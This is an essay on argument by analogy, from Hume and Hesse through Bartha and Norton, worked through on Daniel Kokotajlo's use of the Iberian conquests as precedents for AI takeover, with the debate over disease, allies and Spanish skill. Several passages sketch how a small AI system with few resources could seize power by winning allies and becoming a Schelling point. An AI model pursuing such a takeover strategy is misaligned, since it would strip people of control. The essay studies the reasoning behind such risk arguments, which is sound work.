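# Telling whether a difference between AI and a historical precedent strengthens or weakens the comparison

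## Why a difference can strengthen an argument from a precedent

An argument from a precedent concludes that because something happened in one case, it is likely, or at least possible, in another. People who try to foresee the effects of AI argue this way because the systems that concern them most do not exist yet, and the past is one of the few sources of evidence. Someone who thinks a few advanced AI systems could take power from a much larger society might point to the early sixteenth-century Iberian conquests, in which small expeditions from Spain and Portugal overcame far larger powers.

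A difference between AI and a precedent can weaken an argument from that precedent, leave it untouched, or strengthen it. To tell which, we need to know something about why things went as they did the first time. The usual reply to such an argument, that AI is different, is true in many respects but does not on its own count for or against the argument.

The *precedent* is the past case, and the *new case* is the one under discussion. The *outcome* is the result that the argument carries over from the precedent to the new case. A *difference*, which philosophers also call a *disanalogy*, is any way in which the two cases are unlike.

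### The parts of an analogy

Philosophers class this kind of reasoning as argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Paul Bartha, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013, revised 2019) gives it a simple form, in which the precedent and the new case are alike in certain known ways, the precedent had some further feature, and so the new case will have that feature or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, so the argument's strength depends on how much the premises support the conclusion.

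In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses between two cases the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the precedent that may or may not have a counterpart in the new case, and the outcome starts out as one of these.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, arranged these parts in a table in her book *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which someone might draw up who wondered whether people live on the moon:

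| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

Hesse called the likenesses and differences between the two cases *horizontal* relations, which run across the table. *Vertical* relations run down a column. They hold within a single case and are usually causal. For example, the Earth's atmosphere is part of the reason people can live on it. Anyone who reads only across the rows finds one likeness and one difference, which seem to cancel out. Reading down the left-hand column shows that the difference matters more, because people need air, while the planet's roundness does little to help them live there.

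### The rule that every difference weakens the argument

Most people who object that a new case is different have a horizontal rule in mind, one that judges an analogy by how similar the two cases are. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) says that whenever you depart from the similarity of the cases, however little, "you diminish proportionably the evidence". Logic textbooks give a milder version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among their standard guidelines: more similarities strengthen an analogy and more differences weaken it.

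Under this rule, support for the conclusion rises with the number of known similarities (*n*) and falls with the number of features that only the precedent had (*r*) and the number that only the new case has (*s*).

This fails in several ways. First, nobody knows how to count differences. "AI is software" might be one difference from a sixteenth-century army, or a critic could split it into a dozen (it needs no food, it does not age, it can run in several places at once). Worse, the formula gives support to arguments that deserve none. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as", said of swans, is logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups. Because of that likeness, the formula gives some support to the absurd conclusion that congruent line segments do too.

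Textbooks say that only relevant similarities and differences matter. This rule correctly excludes differences that have no bearing on the outcome, but it leaves in place the assumption that any relevant difference must count against the conclusion.

### Microbes in Antarctica and on Mars

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to that assumption. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes. By analogy, simple life might exist on Mars, which is also very cold. But Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, so one can make the argument about either present-day Mars or ancient Mars.

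The Antarctic microbes lend more support to life on early Mars than to life on Mars today, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, since both are freezing. Cold hinders life, and the microbes live in those lakes in spite of it, so the prospects for life were better when Mars was warmer. Hume's rule gets this backwards, because it implies that the closer resemblance should lend more support.

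The Antarctic lakes are evidence against the objection that freezing temperatures rule out life. An argument for life on present-day Mars depends heavily on that evidence, but an argument for life on ancient Mars depends on it less because the objection was already weaker there.

Counting more sophisticated likenesses does not help. The example's actual target is the structure-mapping theory of the psychologist Dedre Gentner, an influential account on which an analogy rests on shared relations and not on shared surface features. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as similarity in which one system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. In the theory's original form, the better analogy is the one that matches the larger interconnected system of relations. Present-day Mars wins on that measure too, because cold and its effects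 match along with everything else. The measure registers that a causal relation is there and takes no account of whether the cause promotes the outcome or hinders it. (Much of Gentner's work describes how people draw analogies, and the counterexample does not touch that. It tells against using the theory to grade them.)

*The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) quotes a passage in which Hesse wrote that an argument is strong if the shared properties favour the outcome causally, and weak or invalid if the differing properties "tend causally to prevent" it. This covers only likenesses that help the outcome and differences that hinder it. The Mars example has the other two combinations. The cold of present-day Mars is a likeness that hinders, and the warmth of ancient Mars is a difference that helps.

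Hume's rule is partly justified when nobody knows the causes. The outcome occurred in the precedent, which is some evidence that the circumstances there favoured it. Changing one of those circumstances without knowing its effect is therefore more likely to remove something useful than it would be in a case picked at random. So it is reasonable to lose some confidence because of a difference, until someone finds out what the differing factor did. Ignorance is a reasonable ground for caution in general. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected this argument later because so little was known about the planets' other properties.

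### Which differences matter

Hesse's own test for differences was strict. An analogy is unacceptable if any of the precedent's essential properties or causal relations fall in the negative analogy, meaning the known differences between the two cases. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

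The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say which properties are "essential" to a comparison without knowing what conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Bartha's own *articulation model*, published in 2010, starts from the conclusion and has two conditions.

The condition of *prior association* concerns only the precedent. It requires a clear connection, within the precedent, between the features that the two cases share and the outcome, and the person making the argument has to state that connection. The connection may be causal, but in mathematics it will be a proof, and in other fields it may be a statistical correlation. Any feature of the precedent that the connection relies on is a critical feature.

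*Potential for generalization*, the condition on the new case, requires a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold there. This means that no critical feature is known to be missing. A difference in a critical feature, called a critical disanalogy, can block the argument. Other differences don't block it, however large they are.

Some British negligence cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as examples of analogy, show how to apply the two conditions. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The court reasoned that a manufacturer owes reasonable care where carelessness could foreseeably harm the consumer and the consumer has no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent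 repairs had caused a lift to collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

The prior association separates the crane from the lift, although a count of likenesses would group the two machines together and leave out the bottle of ginger beer. The association depends on foreseeable harm and the lack of any chance to inspect, and the lift, unlike the crane, shares the second feature with the ginger beer. It doesn't matter that one is a drink and the other a machine, because the court's reasoning didn't depend on that difference.

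Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, imagines an exchange between an enthusiastic advocate of an analogy and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. In such an exchange, a critic who replies "AI is different" has to name a feature that contributed to the outcome of the precedent and that the new case lacks.

In this simple form, the two conditions separate differences that may block the argument from those that do not, but they do not identify the differences that strengthen it. To identify those, the account of the precedent has to include the factors that worked against the outcome as well as the ones that produced it. The full model includes such factors. According to Norton's summary, one of its criteria for predictions based on probability is that any counteracting causes should be too weak to defeat the conclusion.

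### Words for what a factor did

A couple sold their flat within a week of listing it, and their upstairs neighbour wants to know whether hers will sell as fast. In this example, the sale downstairs is the precedent, and selling within a week is the outcome.

- An *enabling cause* is a factor that made the outcome more likely in the precedent. The flat was two minutes from a railway station, and buyers wanted that.
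- A *limiting cause* is a factor that made the outcome less likely, or smaller. The couple sold in January, when few people were looking. Philosophers also call such a factor a counteracting cause; psychologists, who have run experiments on how people reason about it, tend to say preventive cause.
- An *idle factor* was present and made no difference to the outcome. The front door was green.
- The *sign* of a difference is plus if the difference makes the outcome more likely in the new case, minus if it makes the outcome less likely, and zero if it does neither. The neighbour will be selling in May, when more buyers are about, and that difference has a plus sign.
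- An *a fortiori argument* (Latin for "from the stronger") concludes that what held in the precedent holds with more reason in the new case, because the differences favour it. If the couple could sell in a week in January with damp in the hall, then the neighbour, with a dry flat of the same size at the same price, should manage it in May.

The sign needs a more exact statement, since everything else rests on it. It compares two probabilities, both of them about the new case. One is the probability of the outcome in the new case as it is. The other is the probability that the outcome would have there if the differing factor were as it was in the precedent, with the rest of the new case left alone. Write P(O | new) for the first and P(O | new, factor as before) for the second. The sign is then the sign of

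P(O | new) − P(O | new, factor as before).

This expression does not include overall resemblance. Making Mars warmer would make it less like Antarctica but more likely to have life, so the sign is plus. Changing one flat's door from green to red also makes the two flats less alike, but the sign is zero.

A difference can strengthen an argument and still leave its conclusion unlikely. Ancient Mars was a better candidate for life than present-day Mars, but it may have had none.

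Whether a difference strengthens or weakens the argument also depends on which outcome the argument predicts, so the outcome has to be stated precisely. In the 1930s, for example, physicists began to model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Norton recounts that John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed likenesses between the two, such as a volume that grows roughly in proportion to the number of particles. They also listed serious differences, such as that molecules in a drop follow classical mechanics while particles in a nucleus follow quantum mechanics. They then tested the model's predictions. The gaps it predicted between the energy levels of excited nuclei were too large, but it did well at predicting the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. The differences were the same for both predictions, so judging how alike a nucleus and a drop are could not have shown which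 prediction was good.

### Norton's objection to general rules

Examples like this lead the philosopher of science John Norton to a more radical conclusion, that the search for a general schema to separate good analogies from bad ones is hopeless. A simple schema accepts bad analogies, as with the swans. Elaborate ones such as Bartha's, in his view, always leave some step to intuition, and adding conditions only moves that step elsewhere. A particular fact about the two cases, which Norton calls the *fact of analogy*, justifies an analogy, and we assess the analogy by investigating that fact.

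Norton's clearest example is Galileo's inference in 1610 that there are mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow and merge with it. The same thing happens on Earth at dawn, when the sun strikes the peaks before the plains. Norton argues that the inference depends very little on this resemblance, and rests instead on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the mountains follow from geometry, which also gives a height of about four miles for the tallest. Instead of the Earth, Galileo could have used a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose catches the light first.

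Bartha, replying to a version of the chapter that Norton posted in 2018, accepts that no universal schema exists and says he never meant to offer one. He objects that Norton's alternative works only where somebody can identify the fact of analogy and support it independently, as Galileo could with optics, and that often nobody can. For example, nineteenth-century physicists who compared the spectral lines of hydrogen to the notes of a tuning fork had no independent reason to think that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. The comparison eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to pursue it, whereas on Norton's account they had no warrant for it.

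Arguments about AI from history are more like the tuning fork example than the mountains example, because no established law covers both a sixteenth-century expedition and a future AI system in the way that the laws of optics cover both the Earth and the moon. If we required such a law, we would have to stop arguing from precedents altogether, but relying on general resemblance instead doesn't work either.

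A procedure between the two is still possible, provided it isn't presented as a logic. It can direct attention to the vertical relations and help us ask, in a sensible order, what exactly the outcome was, what produced it and what held it back, and which of those factors has changed. Norton is right that the answers have to come from the facts of each case. We need biologists to establish whether cold hinders microbes, and historians to establish what helped or hindered the Iberian expeditions.

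## Reconstructing how the precedent's outcome came about

The first step in telling whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison is to set AI aside and work out what happened in the precedent. This means identifying which outcome the argument carries over to AI, then listing what helped cause that outcome and what worked against it. This is much like Bartha's condition of prior association, which requires a stated connection between the precedent's features and its outcome.

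People who already have a view about AI can easily fill such a list with the factors that suit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had based an argument on the Iberian conquests, guarded against this before reading a 1,400-page history of them. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find, with a probability for most items, so that he could not learn the facts first and then decide that they supported him. He graded his predictions afterwards.

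### The three conquests

Kokotajlo first made his argument in a 2020 blog post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He was not a historian and had then read only Wikipedia articles on the subject.

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. (Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook chapter, gives 450 men and 16 horses, while Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, gives about 400 soldiers.) The Mexica ruled the Aztec empire of several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000, and took tribute from subject peoples who resented them. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on his way inland and allied with others, including the Tlaxcalans. In November he marched on the capital with a few hundred Spaniards and some 6,000 indigenous warriors. The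 emperor, Moctezuma, let him in, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him.

This arrangement collapsed in 1520. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his landed to arrest him. He marched to the coast, defeated it and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, his captain Pedro de Alvarado mistook a religious celebration for a rebellion and slaughtered thousands of people, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. The massacre started an actual rebellion, during which Moctezuma died. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June, losing half their men and thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés attacked again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and an indigenous army (75,000 warriors in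 the textbook, 80,000 to 200,000 in Kokotajlo's post). Tenochtitlan fell late that summer.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, possibly of smallpox, had already weakened the empire, and Atahualpa had just won a five-year civil war for the throne. He agreed to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca, with about 40,000 soldiers stationed nearby, which Macmillan describes as an attempt to trap them. Pizarro ambushed him first, collected an enormous ransom and executed him in 1533. He took the capital, Cuzco, the same year with help from Inca factions. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not gain full control until 1572.

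In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world trade, and shut everyone else out. According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers at a time. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Local allies were crucial, but neither plague nor civil war played a part.

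### What Kokotajlo concluded from them

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo responded to what he called a simplistic model of how much power a takeover requires. In this model, an AI system that appears in some laboratory starts with very little money and few resources. It could take over only by becoming more powerful than everyone else put together, which would require godlike intelligence or technology.

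He offered the conquistadors as counterexamples. They began with a tiny fraction of the resources of the regions they attacked, and their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. He said their early guns took two minutes to reload and that they did most of their fighting with swords.

Kokotajlo's own explanation combines technology with what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. To argue that technology was not enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly, and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. This argument is only as strong as his guess about how it would have ended. He also doubts that one small region happened to produce so many brilliant commanders at once. He thinks it more likely that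 they had experience, whereas their opponents had never dealt with such invaders. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

In the talk, he described takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. A conqueror becomes the claimant everyone expects everyone else to back, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Each victory brings allies who fight in the next battle, so he never has to defeat all his rivals at once.

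Kokotajlo's post concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite having few resources, only a modest edge in technology and cunning, little initial knowledge of the place, and quarrels within its own ranks. The word "despite" implies that the shortage of resources, the ignorance and the quarrels made conquest harder. That is a causal claim, and it needs support from the historical record like any other.

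### Choosing the outcome

"Conquest" can refer to several outcomes, and each has its own list of causes.

If the outcome to be explained is winning battles against larger armies, weapons and horses are among the most important causes. By Kokotajlo's count, Cortés won seven pitched battles against forces five to fifty times the size of his own before he first reached Tenochtitlan. Smallpox had not yet arrived, so it cannot have contributed to those victories.

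Cortés seized the Aztec capital twice. In 1519 he entered with Emperor Moctezuma's permission and then controlled the city by holding Moctezuma hostage, so the causes include the emperor's decision to admit him. The siege of 1521 required tens of thousands of allied warriors and a fleet of small ships that the Spaniards built for the surrounding lake. By then smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

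Holding a territory took much longer. For years the Spaniards left local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system. In Peru, a guerrilla war in the Upper Amazon lasted 36 years, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*. The historian Matthew Restall considers it a myth that the conquest was complete, and argues that it continued throughout the sixteenth century. Cooperation from local elites mattered far more to holding territory than anything that happened at Cajamarca.

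A fourth possible outcome is the collapse of the indigenous population. Disease was a major cause, and Cortés's diplomatic skill had little to do with it.

The choice affects whether there was a conquest to explain at all. A reader commenting on *predictions questions about conquistadors* said there was no conquest, at least not in the sense that Germany conquered Poland. He cited Restall and said Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* makes the case even more forcefully. On this account, Cortés and Pizarro brought down two new and very unpopular empires by relying on local allies, and no one directly controlled most people in the region until much later. The Portuguese became one minor power among many in the Indian Ocean and achieved little in Japan or China.

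Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but kept the word. He counts people as conquered once they have no realistic chance of expelling the invader, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive.

That is a sensible choice for an argument about AI, where the worry is that humans might lose the ability to correct a mistake, but it makes the outcome harder to date. Manco Inca's rebellion suggests that the conquest of Peru could still have been reversed for some time after Cuzco fell. The outcome that best fits Kokotajlo's argument is that a small outside force takes control of a much larger state within a few years, and nobody manages to remove it afterwards. Mexico and Peru fit this description. Afonso fits only part of it, because he took ports and left the empires behind them in place.

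### Steel, horses and ships

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he instead gives five causes: epidemic disease, disunity among indigenous peoples, Spanish weapons, differences in how the two sides fought, and a wider age of expansion in which the Mexica and the Incas had also been building empires.

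The weapon he means is the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the obsidian blades of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes. Guns mattered less because the Spaniards had few roads on which to move cannon, and damp weather often made gunpowder useless. The military historian John Guilmartin, quoted in a passage reproduced on the blog Far Outliers (2012), similarly held that no single factor explains Spanish success in combat, but that the other Spanish advantages took effect within a framework that hand-held weapons created.

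Other readers of the same history rank the weapons differently. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees that the sword was effective but finds Restall less convincing when he disputes the superiority of Spanish weaponry in general. After his own reading, Kokotajlo put horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He wrote that pikes, which infantry use to resist cavalry, were probably the Mexica's best chance of stopping the Spaniards, but that the Mexica never quite mastered them. He put ships last, then doubted that placement because the fleet on the lake may have been necessary for the siege.

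The evidence on armour is mixed. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which Kokotajlo said was more comfortable and almost as good.

These writers all accept that steel and horses contributed to the outcome. They disagree about how to rank the causes by importance, but that disagreement doesn't have to be settled to tell whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison.

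### Allies, division and Spanish skill

By 1521, about 99% of the soldiers Cortés commanded were indigenous. Most people now accept that he needed them but disagree about why he had them.

Kokotajlo gives much of the credit to the Spaniards' diplomacy. After further reading, he concluded that without some skilful and lucky negotiation, enemies would have wiped out Cortés's force before it reached Aztec territory. Many historians now tell the story from the indigenous side. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books shaped by the New Conquest History, a movement that began in the 1990s and draws on archival sources in indigenous languages. In the afterword to the updated edition of his book, one of the eight, Restall regrets the phrase "native allies" because in many cases local leaders made the alliances with the Spaniards. Stefan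 Rinke, in another of the books, describes the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans as joining the Spaniards to further their own political ends. He presents the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, and Cortés as a typical minor nobleman looking to make his way.

In both accounts the alliances are an enabling cause, but the accounts imply different explanations for the alliances themselves. If the Tlaxcalans wanted to use the Spanish against the Mexica, a less skilled captain might have done almost as well, and the important cause was the division among local peoples. If the alliances took unusual skill, then that skill was a separate cause. Both probably contributed, since Cortés needed an existing resentment to exploit, and several of his decisions could have turned the Tlaxcalans against him.

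Kokotajlo's evidence on this point should also be treated with care, because the long history he read was by William Prescott, the nineteenth-century historian named in Dyck's title. Dyck describes a tradition of writing that follows Prescott, in which strong and resourceful European men are the main actors and indigenous peoples play secondary roles. A reader who relies on such a book is likely to form a high opinion of Spanish cunning. This objection applies less to Prescott's dates and troop movements than to his judgements of character.

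The newer historians have leanings of their own. R. Alan Covey, whose history of the Inca conquest Dyck also reviews, plays down technology and disease, and sees an uncomfortable legacy of older racial explanations in the emphasis on Spanish advantages. That legacy is a good reason to check claims of Spanish superiority carefully, but it isn't evidence about how effective steel swords were in a fight. Covey does have direct evidence that the Spanish advantage was not fixed, including examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

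### The dispute over disease

The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's account came from Matthew Barnett, a reader of the post. Drawing on writers such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he argued that Old World diseases were the main reason for the Spanish victories and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his chosen heir, and their deaths brought on the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, Barnett argued, Cortés came back to find that the Aztec army's chain of command had collapsed.

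If this is right, the conquests are a poor precedent for an AI system that wins through a modest advantage in technology and strategy. They would be a better precedent for an engineered pandemic, and Barnett suggested that people worried about AI should study that possibility instead.

Kokotajlo first replied that Afonso had succeeded without help from disease. Barnett answered that Afonso mostly took trading ports, and that successful military campaigns are common in history.

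Kokotajlo's second reply was that if a small force with a modest advantage took over a region 10,000 times its size after disease had destroyed 90% of the region's power, it would really have beaten something 1,000 times its size, which he thought almost as remarkable. He argued that disease also worked indirectly, by causing disorder and reducing strength, and that civil wars do the same often enough.

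Barnett thought that a state that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because it more or less stops existing. Commanders and officials die along with everyone else, survivors may be blind or busy nursing their families, and crops go untended. Because nobody understood the disease, people may also have blamed one another for it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that Barnett had in mind a loss of power of 99.9% or more, mostly because coordination breaks down. A state that starts with 10,000 times the invaders' power still has 1,000 times their power after losing 90% of it, but only ten times after losing 99.9%. Its defeat by a well-armed and experienced force would then not be surprising.

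The 90% figure was probably too high for the years that matter. Kokotajlo later estimated that the early epidemics killed around half the population, and Barnett himself quoted 40% for the Aztecs. But another critic pointed out that armies generally collapse after losing about a quarter of their soldiers, so a smaller death toll could still have had a large effect.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it compares the Aztecs with the Spaniards alone. The army that took Tenochtitlan was almost entirely indigenous, and smallpox also ravaged Tlaxcala and killed some of its leaders. Insofar as an epidemic weakens two coalitions equally, it barely changes the odds between them. Smallpox probably hurt the Aztec side more, since a crowded city under siege suffers badly, and Macmillan says that the disease greatly aided the final victory. Barnett also noted that neither the Aztecs nor Cortés's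 indigenous allies survived in great numbers, so it was the Spaniards who prospered afterwards. Kokotajlo looked in Prescott for evidence that disease had helped the Spaniards keep control later, and found little or none.

The two debaters nearly agreed on what would settle the matter. Cortés and Pizarro won by getting local people to join or obey them, so the question was whether those people would have done so without the epidemics. Kokotajlo said he would concede if the histories showed that desperation caused by disease had made people open to Spanish proposals. In the meantime, he added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion.

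He later withdrew it, saying that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. His notes on Prescott give some of the reasons. Cortés had effectively ruled from Tenochtitlan for several months before smallpox arrived, and the uprising that drove him out followed a massacre that was not inevitable. The emperor who succeeded Cuitláhuac seemed just as competent. Kokotajlo concluded that without disease Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%.

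This only partly justifies withdrawing the caveat. Suppose Cortés had a 20% chance of success without smallpox and a 60% chance with it. Kokotajlo's prediction would still be correct, but the disease would have tripled Cortés's chance of success. The claim that small forces can *occasionally* conquer large states doesn't need the caveat, because disease does not seem to have been indispensable. But the caveat is still relevant to how often they do, because a cause can make success much more likely without being necessary.

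Restall gives disease a larger role. In the passage that Far Outliers reproduces, he writes that disease, native disunity and Spanish steel explain most of the outcome, and that removing any one of them would have affected the chance of failure. But a writer for the History News Network warns against using germs as a blanket explanation for colonial American history, because it makes Spanish and other European violence seem incidental.

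### Comparing cases with and without the factor

One way to test a factor's role is to find a similar case where that factor was missing. Ideally the two cases would be alike in everything else, but such pairs are rare.

Afonso's campaigns often come up in the dispute over disease because they show that a small Iberian force could repeatedly defeat larger powers without an epidemic. But they are weak evidence about whether Cortés could have taken over an empire without smallpox, because Afonso had more reinforcements and support from home than Cortés, a more limited goal, and better ships than his enemies.

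Barnett's comparison with Africa has a similar problem. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer African societies until the late nineteenth century, even though many of those societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. However, tropical diseases also killed Europeans in Africa, until quinine gave them some protection, and the disease nagana killed their horses. Africa therefore differed from Mexico in both its people's immunity and the invaders' vulnerability to local diseases. Kokotajlo argued that if disease kept Europeans out, the African case was not a fair test of their technology and experience.

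The Maya of Yucatán are a better comparison. They faced Spanish weapons and had no more immunity to European diseases than the Aztecs did, but they had no single ruler or capital. Macmillan notes that the Spaniards did not completely crush Maya independence until the end of the seventeenth century. In Yucatán, the Spaniards could not capture an emperor and give orders through him, or capture a capital and take over its system for collecting tribute.

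This comparison also shows that "political division" can mean two things with opposite effects. Where a single ruler governed resentful subjects, the Spaniards gained allies and had a single center of power to capture. The Maya were divided into many independent towns, which hindered the Spaniards, so recording division only as an enabling factor would be wrong for the Maya.

Episodes within a single conquest can also be compared. The four columns of Spanish reinforcements that Manco Inca destroyed presumably carried similar equipment to the men who had taken Cuzco, so steel and horses were not enough to win. By then the Incas had some experience of fighting Spaniards, which fits Kokotajlo's view that inexperience had hurt them earlier.

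Epidemics elsewhere could help test the role of disease. Kokotajlo predicted, but had not yet checked, that the Black Death did not allow small groups of outsiders to take over European states. He said that evidence to the contrary would count in favour of disease as an explanation. If his prediction is right, mass death was not sufficient for a takeover, but disease could still have helped conquerors who had other advantages.

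### Following the order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, so even a rough chronology can rule some explanations out.

In Mexico, Cortés made his alliance with Tlaxcala before October 1519 and took Moctezuma hostage soon after he reached the capital that November. According to EBSCO, smallpox first broke out near the landing place at Cempoalla after the second Spanish force arrived. An enslaved man from Cuba may have brought it, and it reached Tenochtitlan later in 1520. Disease therefore cannot explain the original alliances or the first seizure of the city. It can help explain the siege of 1521, because by then it had killed an emperor and many of the defenders.

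Small errors in the chronology can suggest the wrong cause. Kokotajlo's summary introduces the Tlaxcalans only after the Spaniards flee the city, at about the time smallpox was spreading. A reader who relied on it might think the epidemic had pushed the Tlaxcalans into the alliance, but the textbook's earlier date for the alliance rules this out.

In Peru, by contrast, the epidemic came years before Pizarro. If Barnett is right about its effects, it led to the war that gave Pizarro a divided empire and a new emperor travelling to his coronation. Kokotajlo agreed that disease acted mainly through the civil war and the smaller number of soldiers. He added that Pizarro would have had just as good a chance if the population had been naturally lower and the civil war had started for some other reason. He may be right that other causes could have had the same effect, but disease would still be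 part of how this outcome came about.

Timing can rule out a cause, but to show that an earlier event contributed to a later one, a historian needs evidence about the steps between them, such as what the Tlaxcalan leaders said when they debated the alliance.

### Including the expeditions that failed

People who study only successful conquests find out which factors the winners had. They also need to know whether the losers had them.

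Suppose twelve expeditions set out with steel swords and three succeed. Steel cannot explain why those three did better than the other nine, since all twelve had it. It might still have been necessary, since nobody tried without it. If the winners found local allies and the losers did not, the allies are a more promising explanation. Someone who looked only at the three winners would see that they had both steel and allies, and could not tell which made the difference.

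Kokotajlo considered the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such successful conquerors from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had not had many failures. The two biggest empires in the Americas both fell, and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also predicted, knowing only about Cortés and Pizarro, that he would find a similar story elsewhere at around the same time, and he discovered Afonso by searching for one.

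Making the prediction first was better than choosing all three cases with hindsight. But he was looking for another success, and he might have found one even if dozens of other expeditions had failed.

At the talk, an audience member asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who had failed. He said that probably six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. In another exchange, a critic raised Juan Ponce de León, who died trying to found a colony in Florida. Kokotajlo roughly guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, which would put the success rate between a third and a half. That is still high for such small forces, but nobody in these exchanges had compiled the list of expeditions needed to test the guess.

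Failures also help to show how much of an outcome was luck. Cortés came close to destruction several times. Kokotajlo argues against luck as the explanation because three conquerors in a row would have had to be lucky, but their successes were not independent. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out and based his strategy on what Cortés had done. If Cortés was lucky to survive, part of Pizarro's success depended on the same luck.

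### The likely role of each factor

A causal model of the precedent can be a simple list, if each entry includes its evidence. The roles below are the parts that factors played in one outcome, a small outside force taking lasting control of a much larger state within a few years. Confidence refers to whether a factor played the role listed, and confidence in how much it mattered is often lower. Afonso is included only for comparison.

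| Factor | Likely role | Confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous allies | Enabling | High | They made up almost all of the army that took Tenochtitlan |
| Resentment or civil war within an empire | Enabling | High | It supplied allies in both Mexico and Peru |
| A single ruler and capital | Enabling | Moderate | The Maya had neither and held out until the late seventeenth century |
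| Steel weapons and horses | Enabling | High | Cortés won battles before smallpox came; writers disagree about which mattered most |
| Ships | Enabling in Mexico; idle in Peru once Pizarro had landed | Moderate | The fleet on the lake served in the siege; Afonso's ships were central to his campaigns |
| Spanish experience and diplomatic skill | Enabling | Moderate | Pizarro learned from Cortés, but local leaders had reasons of their own to ally |
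| Epidemic disease in Mexico | Idle in the first seizure of the capital; enabling in the second | High on timing, low on size | It arrived in 1520 and struck both sides |
| Epidemic disease in Peru | Enabling, mainly through the civil war | Moderate | It came before Pizarro and probably killed the emperor and his heir |
| Inca ignorance of the Spaniards | Enabling | Moderate | The Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' fate; slow communication had other effects too |
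| Scarcity of Spanish soldiers | Limiting | High | Larger armies nearly destroyed Cortés several times |
| Quarrels among the Spaniards | Mostly limiting | Low | They drew Cortés away from the capital, but also brought him the men sent to arrest him |
| Belief that the Spaniards were gods | Idle | Moderate | Most historians now think that few Aztecs took the idea seriously |
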